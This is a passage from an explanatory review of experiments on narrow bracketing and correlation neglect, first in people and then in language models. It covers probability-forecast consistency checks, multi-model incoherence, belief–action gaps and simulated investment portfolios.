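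The lack of people in the middle suggests that people either consider the total or don't, rather than considering it to varying degrees. The same person may still do so in one task and not in another. The share of broad bracketers was 28% with the fruit, 10% with the strangers and 3% with the risky assets, even though the last two tasks used the same budgets. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may be more willing to combine decisions when a task seems to have a right answer than when it depends on their preferences.

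People can also combine the wrong things. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine going to see a play. If they had just lost a $10 bill, 88% would still pay $10 for a ticket. If they had lost a $10 ticket they had already bought, only 46% would buy another. Both losses are $10, but people seem to add the second ticket to the cost of the first and conclude that $20 is too much for a play. They group expenses by subject instead of considering how much money they have left.

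### Forgetting work already promised

Fallucchi and Kaufmann looked for narrow bracketing in work, which gets harder as people tire. They recruited online workers to decode twelve-letter sequences into numbers and asked how much extra pay they would want to decode 15 more.

Some workers chose between two totals: 15 sequences for $6, or 30 sequences for a larger sum. On average, they wanted $2.88 more for the larger job. Other workers faced the same two jobs, but described as 15 compulsory sequences plus a choice of 15 extra or none. They wanted only $2.07 for the extra 15, even though the page displayed the compulsory work prominently and they only had to add 15 to 15 to get the total. Another group had no compulsory sequences and wanted $2.31 for doing 15. The difference between $2.07 and $2.31 is not statistically significant, so the workers with compulsory sequences may have priced the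 extra batch as if the compulsory one did not exist.

The gap was smaller when the choice was between 30 and 45 sequences in total. Workers who saw the totals wanted $2.99 on average, against $2.70 for those who did not. Fallucchi and Kaufmann left out roughly one in four sets of answers because they were inconsistent, such as accepting the work at one price and refusing it at a higher one. In a follow-up, they described the extra sequences as coming "after" the compulsory ones, hoping that workers would picture themselves already tired. The average demand for the larger job rose from $2.70 to $2.96, close to the $2.99 wanted by workers who saw the totals. This evidence is weak, because the difference was barely significant and most of the follow-up took place after the first Covid lockdowns, when the pool of workers may have changed.

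### Ignoring correlation

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman suspected that choosing an investment portfolio was so complex that people couldn't combine the options without computational aids, even if they wanted to. Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, tested people on a very simple version. They gave 146 students in Berlin pairs of investment problems that looked different but offered the same possible results. In one pair, the students divided their money between assets E and F in one problem and between G and H in the other. Each asset's payment in euros depended on which of four equally likely events happened.

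| Asset | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| F | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| G | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 18 | 24 |

G is the same as E, and H is half E and half F. The safest choice is therefore to split the money equally between E and F in the first problem and to put everything into H in the second. E and F are uncorrelated, but G and H have a correlation of 0.71, so adding G to H only increases the risk.

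In the first problem, the average student's choice was fairly close to the safest one, equivalent to putting 13% in G and the rest in H. But when the students chose between G and H directly, they put 44% in G. Over four such pairs of problems, 61% of students never chose the same portfolio in both problems of a pair, and only one student always did. A small slip would spoil an exact match, so the direction of the errors is more informative. It fits people who treat correlated assets as independent, but also people who split their money evenly. In the model that Eyster and Weizsäcker preferred, 91% of students ignored correlation completely and gave too little weight to differences in the assets' own risks.

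Another of their tasks avoided the problem of even splitting by offering only two ready-made portfolios. One had a higher average return, while the other was safer because its two assets tended to offset each other. When students saw the assets and had to work out the combinations themselves, 29 out of 30 chose the riskier portfolio. When other students saw what each portfolio as a whole would pay, 20 out of 39 did.

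This differs from narrow bracketing because the students made a single decision about a whole portfolio. They had all the figures in front of them and had passed a test on how payment worked. Eyster and Weizsäcker also describe a 2009 experiment by Kallir and Sonsino, in which people could correctly predict one asset's return from another's but didn't use this knowledge when they invested. Most of the language models that Zhao and colleagues tested showed a similar gap.

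### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

Judging choices in isolation can also make people too timid. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such tosses.

A hundred tosses would win him $5,000 on average. He would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, which has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of happening. Somebody who is offered these bets one at a time over the years, and refuses each because a single toss is too risky, gives up that expected gain.

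The same dislike of losses can lead the colleague to refuse one toss but accept two. Suppose a lost dollar hurts 2.5 times as much as a gained dollar pleases. The value of one toss is 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.5 × 100 = −25, so he should refuse. Two tosses together have a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. Their value is 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so he should accept.

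Experiments have found the same kind of timidity. Ellis and Freeman cite a 1997 study by Gneezy and Potters, in which people invested less in a risky asset when they decided and saw the results one period at a time than when they had to commit for three periods.

Samuelson, however, thought his colleague was wrong to want the hundred tosses. He proved that anyone who would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to must also refuse the series. After 99 tosses, the colleague would rather not make the last one, whatever has happened so far, so he should prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same argument he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. A loss over the whole series is very unlikely, but it could be as large as $10,000, and he has to consider how much that would hurt.

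This reply holds if the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse the toss at every level of wealth from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. Someone with constant absolute risk aversion meets the second condition, because wealth never changes their answer. But the colleague may not meet it. If he measures gains and losses from the wealth he started with, he will accept another toss once he is $200 ahead, since even a loss would leave him $100 up. He can then refuse one toss and accept two without contradicting himself. If he instead experiences each toss as a new gain or loss, he will want to back out of every toss in the series he asked for, and Samuelson is right to call him inconsistent.

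In a footnote, Samuelson conceded that a long series might be worth taking if the toss became acceptable at higher wealth and losses did not become unbearable at lower wealth. Other economists later identified general conditions under which someone who refuses one bet should accept a long enough series of them. In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) argues that these conditions don't cover the usual assumption that people become more willing to take a given risk as they get richer. He proves that, for small bets and smooth utility functions, such people need more wealth to accept many bets than to accept one.

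He also gives numerical examples with larger bets. With one common utility function, a person must have $401 to accept the colleague's toss once and $1,103 to accept it eleven times. The larger figure mostly reflects the danger of ruin, since eleven losses would leave that person with $3. Whelan's smooth functions exclude the sharp difference between gains and losses that the colleague gave as his reason, so Whelan's result doesn't settle whether the colleague was inconsistent.

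Samuelson suggested that a better request would be a hundred tosses that each win $2 or lose $1. The average gain is still $50 and the maximum loss is still $100, as with the original single toss, but the chance of losing anything falls from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 2,300. Spreading a fixed amount over many independent bets reduces risk, but adding more bets of the original size increases the maximum loss.

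### Which designs would work on language models

These experiments all tested people, but a researcher could give several of them to a language model unchanged. The fruit-buying task is probably the most useful because its payment formula specifies exactly what to maximise, so a bad basket can't be due to an unusual taste for risk. Asking the same model to choose from a list of final baskets would test whether it can do the arithmetic.

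The paired gambles can also be given to a model unchanged, because choosing the dominated combination is a mistake whatever the model's attitude to risk, but the model may have read about them. Crowley and Bloom reproduce the gambles with their original amounts in *AD/BC Problem*, on a public website, and note that they also appear in Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Changing the amounts or using Rabin and Weizsäcker's less famous pairs would make it harder for a model to rely on a remembered answer. The Berlin investment problems need no changes either, provided that the model sees the two versions in separate sessions.

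The decoding task relies on workers getting tired, so a version for AI models would need a substitute for tiredness. This could be a limited allowance of tool calls, with some already committed before the model decides whether to take on more work. Samuelson's bet is the least useful of these tests, because a model that refused one toss and accepted a hundred might have a consistent reason for doing so.

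## Experiments on models asked one question at a time

A researcher can isolate a language model's answers more completely than a person's. People remember earlier questions, but a model in a fresh session has no information from other sessions unless the software supplies it. Most experiments of this kind measure only the probabilities a model states, but a few also examine how it uses them.

### Checking forecasts before anyone knows the answer

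Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues developed the method that later researchers built on, and described it in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They took forecasting questions from prediction websites and news articles, and used a model to write logically related versions of each. They asked the forecasting model each question separately, then tested the answers against ten rules of probability. They credit the basic idea to a 2023 paper by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, who found that GPT-4 contradicted itself on simple pairs such as a question and its opposite.

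Paleka and colleagues measured a contradiction by imagining a trader who bets against the model. If the trader moves the price of an event from p to q, they earn ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%, and earns about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues counted a set of answers as failing if the trader could guarantee at least this much.

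Adding up the probabilities would be easier, but it would treat all ten-point errors alike. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, yet the trader's guaranteed profit is 0.057, more than five times as much. The profit is larger because the difference between 1% and 11% matters much more to a bettor than the difference between 50% and 60%.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed often:

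| Rule | Failed on website questions | Failed on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| The chance of A and B equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A | 41% | 66% |
| If A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A | 27% | 18% |
| The chance of A and B together fits the chances of A and of B | 24% | 23% |

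The last two rules only set limits, so a model has more room to satisfy them by luck.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Paleka and colleagues checked only selected rules, so they would miss a contradiction that broke none of them. Andrews and Sarkar designed a test that finds every contradiction within a set of events. They gave a model a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The model estimated each event's probability in a separate session.

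A linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice within fixed limits, then chose the opponent's bets. The opponent could buy or sell a ticket on any of the 14 events, staking up to $1 in total, and the program maximised the opponent's lowest profit across the four ranges.

In the contradiction worked through earlier, the program staked a third of a dollar on each of the three tickets involved and nothing on the other eleven, which guaranteed the opponent 1.11 cents.

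That was an unusually bad case for GPT-OSS-120B. Across 100 stock-days (one stock on one date), the guaranteed profit averaged 0.21 cents per dollar staked and reached one cent on only six. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents. All the dates fell after the model's release in August 2025, so it couldn't have remembered the returns from training.

GPT-OSS-120B was nonetheless the most coherent of the 15 models, which included much newer commercial ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent and would have lost 19.9 cents per dollar. On average, making its answers coherent would have required changing at least one of the 14 probabilities by about 20 percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar left each provider's reasoning settings at their defaults, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasoned before answering.

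Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, at least for GPT-OSS-120B. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated every question five times, 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs reduced incoherence only modestly.

### More links and more distractions

An agent's decisions are usually connected in more ways than 14 questions about one stock. Andrews and Sarkar therefore showed GPT-OSS-120B the histories of two stocks and added questions about both, such as the chance that stock A lands in the lowest range and stock B in the highest. These joint questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.24 cents per dollar, which is more than the average guaranteed profit from questions about one stock. Questions that linked returns on different days also raised the profit.

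Part of this increase could come from the number of questions, since every extra question gives the opponent another ticket to trade. Andrews and Sarkar checked this by comparing sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly they were linked. Four questions in each set asked for the chance that stock A would land in each range. In the tightly linked sets, the other four split one of those chances according to where stock B landed, so they had to add up to it. In the loosely linked sets, the other four concerned different ranges of stock A, so they didn't have to add up to any of the first four chances. The tight links raised the guaranteed profit by 0.10 cents per dollar for two stocks and 0.21 cents for two days, so tighter links cause more contradictions even when the number of questions stays the same.

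Extra context sometimes made the answers less coherent. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. The answers became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar supplied a count of how many past returns fell in each range, but much less coherent when they told the model to do the counting itself and use the results as a starting point. This may be because the model miscounted differently in different sessions, although they didn't test that explanation.

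Incoherence rose even when the person asking mentioned something irrelevant, such as having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. Some remarks raised it about tenfold, and the largest increases came from an expression of optimism and from a self-described amateur's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling could raise incoherence by pulling every answer towards 70%, which would make the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to more than 100%.

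In this experiment, all 14 questions for a stock came with the same remark. An agent's prompt changes as it works, so linked questions may come with different distractions, which could cause further contradictions.

### Asking linked questions together

Andrews and Sarkar also varied which questions appeared in the same query. Asking about all 14 events together almost eliminated the contradictions. Pairing each event with its opposite also made the answers more coherent, but pairing events with only a loose logical connection, such as two that partly overlap, made the answers less coherent than asking about each event alone. The choice of which questions to group therefore matters, and putting decisions in one prompt just because they arrived at the same time may not help.

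Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models about real future events, either in separate chats or one after another in a single chat. In the single chat, the model could see the earlier questions and its answers, which is closer to an agent's working record. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B on 30 scenarios. Ten scenarios paired an event with its opposite, ten reworded a question, and ten raised or lowered a threshold in six steps.

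In separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 at some point in 2026, but a 90% chance that it would close below $140. When the questions came in a single chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma failed in only one of the 30 scenarios.

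The failure rates in separate chats probably exaggerate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, as a failure, and the models' answers contained some randomness. At least two of the scenarios were also not strictly equivalent. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Another pair treated Elon Musk's removal as head of Tesla as the opposite of his keeping the job, but he could also resign. The improvement within a single chat is harder to dismiss because the questions were the same as in the separate chats.

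Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no shared record to apply them to across separate chats. However, a model can be consistent within a single chat just by fitting each new answer to the last one. If it first forecasts 35% when it should have said 5%, answering 65% for the opposite event is coherent but equally inaccurate.

### Dividing the questions among several models

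Kotawala studied what happens when different models answer the linked questions. He used three kinds of question set from Paleka and colleagues: an event and its opposite, two events and the chance of both, and two events and the chance of either. He added sets from the prediction market Polymarket in which exactly one of several outcomes must happen, such as the possible winners of an election. There were 469 sets in all. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question.

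Kotawala first corrected each model's answers to be coherent on their own. For each set of questions, he then made four combinations by taking each answer from a randomly chosen model, for a total of 1,876. Any remaining contradiction had to come from combining the models' answers.

| Link between the questions | Combinations with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes happens | 94% |
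| An event and its opposite | 66% |
| Two events and the chance of either | 43% |
| Two events and the chance of both | 33% |

The 66% includes cases where the same model answered both questions, about an event and its opposite. With four models to pick from, this happens a quarter of the time, and a single model's corrected answers can't conflict. When different models answered, they must therefore have contradicted each other in nearly nine cases out of ten. The two lowest shares again belong to rules that only set limits.

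Part of the inconsistency remained when four runs of a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced the mixed panel. The average compositional residual ranged from 0.019 to 0.058, depending on the type of link, compared with 0.058 to 0.118 for the four different models. Contradictions also remained in a run with the models' randomness set to its minimum, which agrees with Andrews and Sarkar's finding that repeated answers barely varied.

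Stronger models made smaller errors, but made them at least as often. Kotawala repeated the Polymarket test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The average residual fell by 39%, from 0.118 to 0.072, but the residual was above zero in 97.8% of combinations, up from 94%. The median residual was a modest 0.042, which for four outcomes means that the probabilities add up to about 108% or 92%. About a quarter of the combinations had a residual above 0.10, which for four outcomes means a total above 120% or below 80%. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, so the test doesn't show how well that model could have done.

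### Letting the specialists see the rule

If specialists contradict each other because none of them can see how its question relates to the others, showing them should reduce the contradictions. In Kotawala's comparison of blind and informed specialists, described earlier, this information cut the average residual from 0.519 to 0.298. The residual fell in 16 of the 20 sets, stayed the same in one and rose in three. In those three, the blind answers had already come close to adding up.

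Specialists that revise their answers at the same time can fail to make them add up to 100%, even if each understands the rule perfectly. Suppose two specialists each give their own candidate 60% in a two-way race. Each sees the other's 60%, concludes that its own answer should be 40%, and changes it. The total moves from 120% to 80%, which is still 20 points from 100%. In Filbry and colleagues' single chat, the model answered the questions in turn, so it could fit its second answer to its first. That may help explain why seeing the earlier answers worked so much better there, although their questions were also simpler.

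The direction of Kotawala's result is more trustworthy than its size. In an earlier experiment on the same 20 sets, a planning model chose the specialists and wrote a briefing for each, and the average residual was only 0.113. Specialists who saw the explicit rule therefore did worse than those who received the planner's briefings. The two procedures differed in several ways, and Kotawala did not determine which differences mattered.

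In a larger test on 100 sets, the average residual was 0.235 when the specialists worked in isolation and 0.090 when the prompt listed the outcomes. The fullest prompt lowered it to 0.081, but this further improvement was not statistically significant, so nearly all the benefit came from the list. Even with the fullest prompt, 99% of the sets remained measurably inconsistent.

### Do incoherent answers lead to bad actions?

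Less coherent forecasters tend to be less accurate. Among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings for coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster's overall inconsistency correlated with its errors at 0.62 on website questions and 0.49 on news questions. But a model's error rate on a general-knowledge exam correlated with its forecasting errors almost as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the relationship may therefore exist only because better models are both more coherent and more accurate.

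The correlation with forecasting errors varied widely between individual checks. For the rule about conditional probabilities, it was 0.92 on website questions. A forecaster could pass the check on an event and its opposite perfectly by answering 50% to everything. The correlation for that check was 0.60 on website questions and −0.36 on news questions, where the more contradictory forecasters were, if anything, more accurate.

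Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to obey particular consistency rules. This made the forecasts more consistent on those rules, but did not reliably make them more consistent on others or more accurate. Training for accuracy, however, seems to improve consistency. According to Isaiah Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced its contradictions on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark.

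A contradiction can lead to a bad action only if the model acts on the probabilities it states. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical diagnoses, asking for the probability and the decision in separate sessions. If a model regularly gives two patients the same 30% chance of a disease but treats only the one who turns out to have it, the model is using information that its stated probability leaves out. The researchers found such a gap, but it was small for the strongest models.

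Smolin and Wilder (2026) used a wider range of decisions in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney-disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 separate prompts, three to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a decision. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

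Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways: as a rule to act if the probability is above 33%, as a choice in which missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as an offer of a bet that wins two points or loses one. All three imply the same choice for somebody who cares only about the average result. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet, which could be risk aversion. The strongest models showed little difference.

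Models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on local hardware, made more basic errors. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked them for a probability based on the evidence alone, then presented the same evidence with stakes attached. The models changed their probabilities when only the stakes had changed, and they chose actions that didn't follow from the probabilities they had just stated. Further training on worked examples of decisions reduced both problems, including in subject areas the training had left out.

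These three studies compare a model's decision with its belief about the same event, but they don't test whether it would take two actions that make no sense together. A model can follow each of its probabilities faithfully and still take two such actions, and its faithfulness then makes the loss larger. Suppose Gemini bought one ticket that pays $1 if China blockades Taiwan and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, each at the price implied by its own probability. It would pay $1.23 for a certain return of $1. A model that ignored its stated probabilities might avoid this loss by accident.

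Many contradictory probability estimates would still lead to the same action, because an action often depends only on whether the probability is above some threshold. In one of the cases that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues used, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. Support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. An agent that estimates 30% in one session and 40% in another will offer support both times. If it estimates 8% and then 10%, it will offer support only the second time, even though these estimates are much closer together.

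Bets are more sensitive, because the stake usually changes with the probability. Kotawala compared bettors who used the models' combined probabilities with bettors who used corrected ones. Both groups spread their whole bankroll over the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities. Over 1,252 bets with exactly one winning outcome, bettors who used the corrected probabilities ended up with about 18% more money per bet, on a geometric average. In a larger group of 1,770 bets, the correction made no measurable difference in the half with the smallest residuals and helped most in the quarter with the largest.

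This differs from the guaranteed loss of a Dutch book, because spreading a bankroll in proportion to the probabilities already makes the stakes add up to 100%. The four forecasts of 39%, 73%, 67% and 71% become stakes of about 16%, 29%, 27% and 28%. Kotawala's correction would make them 1.5%, 35.5%, 29.5% and 33.5%. The corrected bettor ends up with 22% more than the uncorrected one if the 73% forecast comes true, but with only a tenth as much if the 39% forecast does. The measured gain therefore reflects how often the favourites won, as well as the loss caused by inconsistency.

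When Kotawala used staking rules that make the probabilities coherent before placing any bets, the gain from correcting them beforehand fell to about 0.6% per bet, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The damage therefore depends heavily on what happens between the forecasts and the actions. Software that collects all the probabilities before it bets can remove most of the inconsistency. If each specialist places its own bet as soon as it has a forecast, no part of the system has the full set to correct.

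## Simulated investment portfolios

A single model managing a whole portfolio sees every holding and decides on all of them together, so if it takes more risk than it needs to, a division of labour between specialists can't be the reason. Two 2026 studies gave models this task with real market prices. One used 51 stocks over about a week, and the other used six types of asset in several historical periods.

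### Fifty-one stocks in one prompt

In Xue's experiment with 51 large US stocks, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received hourly prices and made a decision every hour for 40 trading hours. Each proposed trade first went through a risk gate, which is software that shrinks or blocks trades that break a limit, such as a cap of 8% of the account on any one stock. A simulator then carried out the trades, with fees, delays and some orders only partly filled.

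The average correlation between pairs of these stocks, ignoring sign, was 0.22. If every pair had a correlation of +0.22, 51 equal holdings would diversify only about as well as four uncorrelated ones.

For comparison, Xue ran a minimum-variance optimiser, which estimates covariances from recent prices and picks the weights that minimise the whole portfolio's variance. The table also includes an equal split among all the stocks and a simple trading rule with no language model. Concentration is the sum of the squared weights (the Herfindahl index), which is about 0.02 for an equal split among 51 stocks and 1 for a single holding.

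| Strategy | Concentration | Edits by the risk gate | Return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.019 | 2,040 | 0.71% | 0.79% |
| Minimum-variance optimiser | 0.023 | 357 | −0.54% | 1.35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.035 | 1,200 | −0.53% | 2.31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.045 | 2,924 | −2.23% | 2.93% |
| Trading rule | 0.062 | 672 | −1.35% | 3.11% |

Both models held more concentrated portfolios than the optimiser and triggered far more edits. Xue takes this as support for a "correlation blind spot", but the number of edits is poor evidence for one. The equal split had only 2% in each stock, far below the 8% cap, yet the gate edited it 2,040 times, or once per stock per hour. Some other limit must have caused those edits, probably one on the total invested.

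The trading rule's portfolio was more concentrated than either language model's, so concentration isn't unique to language models. The index also doesn't account for correlation between holdings. An investor with 10% in each of ten unrelated companies gets the same figure as one with 10% in each of ten banks.

The returns are even less informative. When Xue merely delayed the trading rule's orders, its loss of 1.35% became a gain of 1.96%.

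The positions that the models proposed in pairs of similar stocks are more revealing:

| Model | Pair | Correlation | Proposed share of the account | Share after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GOOGL and GOOG (Alphabet) | 0.994 | 160% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | The same pair, 29 hours later | 0.994 | 160% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Exxon Mobil and Chevron | 0.905 | 160% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GOOGL and GOOG | 0.994 | 100% | 5.9% |
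| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Home Depot and Lowe's | 0.924 | 100% | 8.0% |

In four of these five cases, Xue classed the model's written reason as single-stock momentum, meaning a recent rise that the model expected to continue. The models' reasons rarely mentioned diversification, although Xue gives no count.

### Ignoring correlation or forgetting the budget

Xue concludes that the models failed to use what they knew about pairs of stocks to control the whole portfolio's risk. GPT-5.5's proposals also break the much simpler rule that allocations can't total more than 100% of the account. If it put 80% in GOOGL and 80% in GOOG, those two positions alone added up to 160%, not counting the other 49 stocks.

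A model that ignored correlation but stayed within its budget might put 8% in each of Alphabet's share classes, GOOGL and GOOG, doubling its bet on the company without overspending. A model that puts 80% in each is probably no longer treating the percentages as parts of one account, and may just be scoring how attractive each stock looks. The two stocks would get the same high score because their price histories are almost the same.

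The software may have produced these figures. Xue ran the experiment on TradeArena, an open-source program for testing trading agents. According to its documentation, the default strategy multiplies each stock's score by five and caps the result at a fixed maximum. It does this for each stock separately, with no shared budget, and leaves the total to the risk gate. Version 0.2 has the same rule. A maximum of 80% per stock would explain why three of GPT-5.5's proposals came to exactly 160%. The model could then have reached 80% by giving a stock a score of only 0.16.

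It isn't clear whether the 51-stock experiment used this rule. Xue describes the models' answers in that experiment as allocations, but calls them signals in a related experiment with three assets. If the models supplied only scores, they were right to give GOOGL and GOOG the same one, and the experiment's design caused the isolation. If they wrote the weights themselves, they failed to add up their own proposals. That would be isolated reasoning, but it would show little about how they handle correlation.

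The approved weights also suggest that the models asked for too much of many stocks, whether or not those stocks were related. The 8% cap on each stock allows up to 16% for two, but the gate left these pairs with between 5.9% and 9.5%. TradeArena's documentation describes a further step that scales down every position when the total is too large, which probably explains the lower weights.

Testing unrelated pairs would show whether correlation explains the 80% proposals. If GPT-5.5 also proposed 80% each for two unrelated stocks that it rated equally, correlation would not be the cause. Xue's examples can't test this, because every pair has a correlation above 0.9.

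Some shorter runs have the same weakness. Xue replayed the 2022 fall in technology shares and the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank with the dates hidden. Four models again chose highly correlated pairs, such as two banks, but an equal split would also include both banks.

TradeArena's results page describes results like these as useful for probing reliability but "not enough for strong model-skill claims without independent repetition".

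### Evening out the weights

In a test by Zhao and colleagues, overspending could not affect the result because the software scaled every proposal to fit the account. Ten models, all from Chinese developers, could choose from 98 investments in six classes: shares, bonds, commodities, real estate, cryptocurrencies and cash-like funds. The main test replayed the markets of 2024, and each model made one decision a month from February to December.

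For each decision, a model received 60 trading days of prices, economic indicators, any available news, its current holdings, and tables of the correlations within and between asset classes. It then answered three prompts. The first asked about the outlook for each asset, and the second asked whether to buy, sell or hold it. The third asked for the portfolio weights and included the correlation tables.

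Ten models each built a portfolio for each of three mandates on each of eleven decision dates, producing 330 portfolios with an average of 73 assets. To test whether the portfolios were as well diversified as that average suggests, Zhao and colleagues compared each one, as described earlier, with a copy that had equal weights within each class but was otherwise unchanged.

Suppose a class contains three stocks, each with a volatility of 20%. Two of them have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with both. If a model puts 45% of the money in each of the correlated stocks and 10% in the other, the portfolio's volatility is 17.7%. If it splits the money equally among the three, the volatility is 14.6%, or about 17% lower.

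In the real portfolios, equalizing the weights lowered estimated volatility by 8.5% on average, and average volatility fell on all eleven dates. Equal weighting doesn't account for correlation, but it usually produced a safer portfolio than a model that had the correlation tables in its prompt.

Equalizing the portfolio weights lowered volatility by about 18% for two of Alibaba's Qwen models but by only about 2% for DeepSeek's two models. It raised volatility by up to 7% for three models with a conservative mandate, whose own weights had been safer.

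Zhao and colleagues estimated volatility from the same 60 days of prices the models received. The comparison therefore measures risk that could have been estimated at the time, but not whether the altered portfolios would have been safer afterwards. It also leaves out expected returns. A model that predicted good returns from technology shares could reasonably hold more of them despite some extra volatility.

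The models may also have used hindsight, because they were making decisions for 2024 in 2026 and their training data could have included that year's big winners. Zhao and colleagues describe a portfolio from November 2024 in which ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro held 82 assets. Broadcom and Nvidia, two chip companies with a correlation of 0.765, added more to its risk than any other pair. They contributed 2% of the portfolio's variance as a pair, while the average pair among 82 assets can contribute only about 0.03%. Nvidia and a fund of technology shares, which had a correlation of 0.887, added another 1.1%. A model trained on data showing how well Nvidia did in 2024 might choose these weights even if it could fully account for the correlation.

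### How much of the extra risk comes from correlation

Zhao and colleagues also worked out which terms of the variance formula made the models' portfolios riskier than the copies. Covariance between assets in the same class accounted for 76.4% of the difference, the assets' own variances for 23.5%, and covariance between classes for the remaining 0.1%.

The 76.4% seems to show that the models overlooked correlation, but a preference for volatile assets could produce a similar figure. Covariance depends on volatility as well as correlation, so it rises when an investor moves money into more volatile assets, even if those assets are no more correlated than the rest.

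This effect can be large. Suppose there are 72 stocks with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, and half have a volatility of 15% and half 30%. An investor who puts three times as much in each of the more volatile stocks as in each of the less volatile ones has a higher variance than one who splits the money equally. Covariance accounts for 93% of the increase, even though every pair is equally correlated.

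Zhao and colleagues avoided most of this problem with a separate measure, the average correlation between the assets in each portfolio, which gives more weight to larger and more volatile positions. In the example with 72 stocks, this average is 0.5 for both investors. For the real portfolios, it was higher under the models' weights than under equal weights in 289 of the 330 cases, by 0.033 on average. The models therefore slightly favoured assets that move together. In a broad portfolio with an average correlation of 0.30, a rise of 0.033 adds about 5% to volatility.

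### High marks on covariance questions

Most of the models did well on the two written exercises described earlier, but this may not mean that they had the skill to control the risk and didn't use it. Zhao and colleagues also set the questions without the covariances, and the results suggest that most of the models hadn't needed them.

With two assets, the scores stayed between 0.961 and 1. One sample question shows how this is possible. The task is to find the safest mix of two funds that returns at least 12.24%. A fund of consumer shares returned 20.16% a year, and a bond fund returned 5.04%. The bond fund is much less volatile, so the safest mix contains as much of it as the required return allows. The proportion in the consumer fund is therefore (12.24 − 5.04) / (20.16 − 5.04), or 47.6%, which can be calculated without the covariance.

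The scoring was also lenient. Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the cosine similarity between the model's portfolio weights and the correct ones. If the correct split is 70% and 30%, an answer of 50% each still scores 0.93 out of 1.

The harder exercise had at least three assets and asked for the split with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe asset divided by volatility. Here the covariances made most models do worse:

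| Model | Score with covariances | Score without them | Volatility removed by evening out weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.93 | 0.86 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.99 | 0.66 | 2.1% |
| Hunyuan3-Preview | 0.96 | 0.97 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.23 | 0.32 | 5.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.91 | 0.92 | 6.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.90 | 0.94 | 9.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 9.7% |
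| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.95 | 0.99 | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.80 | 0.81 | 18.1% |

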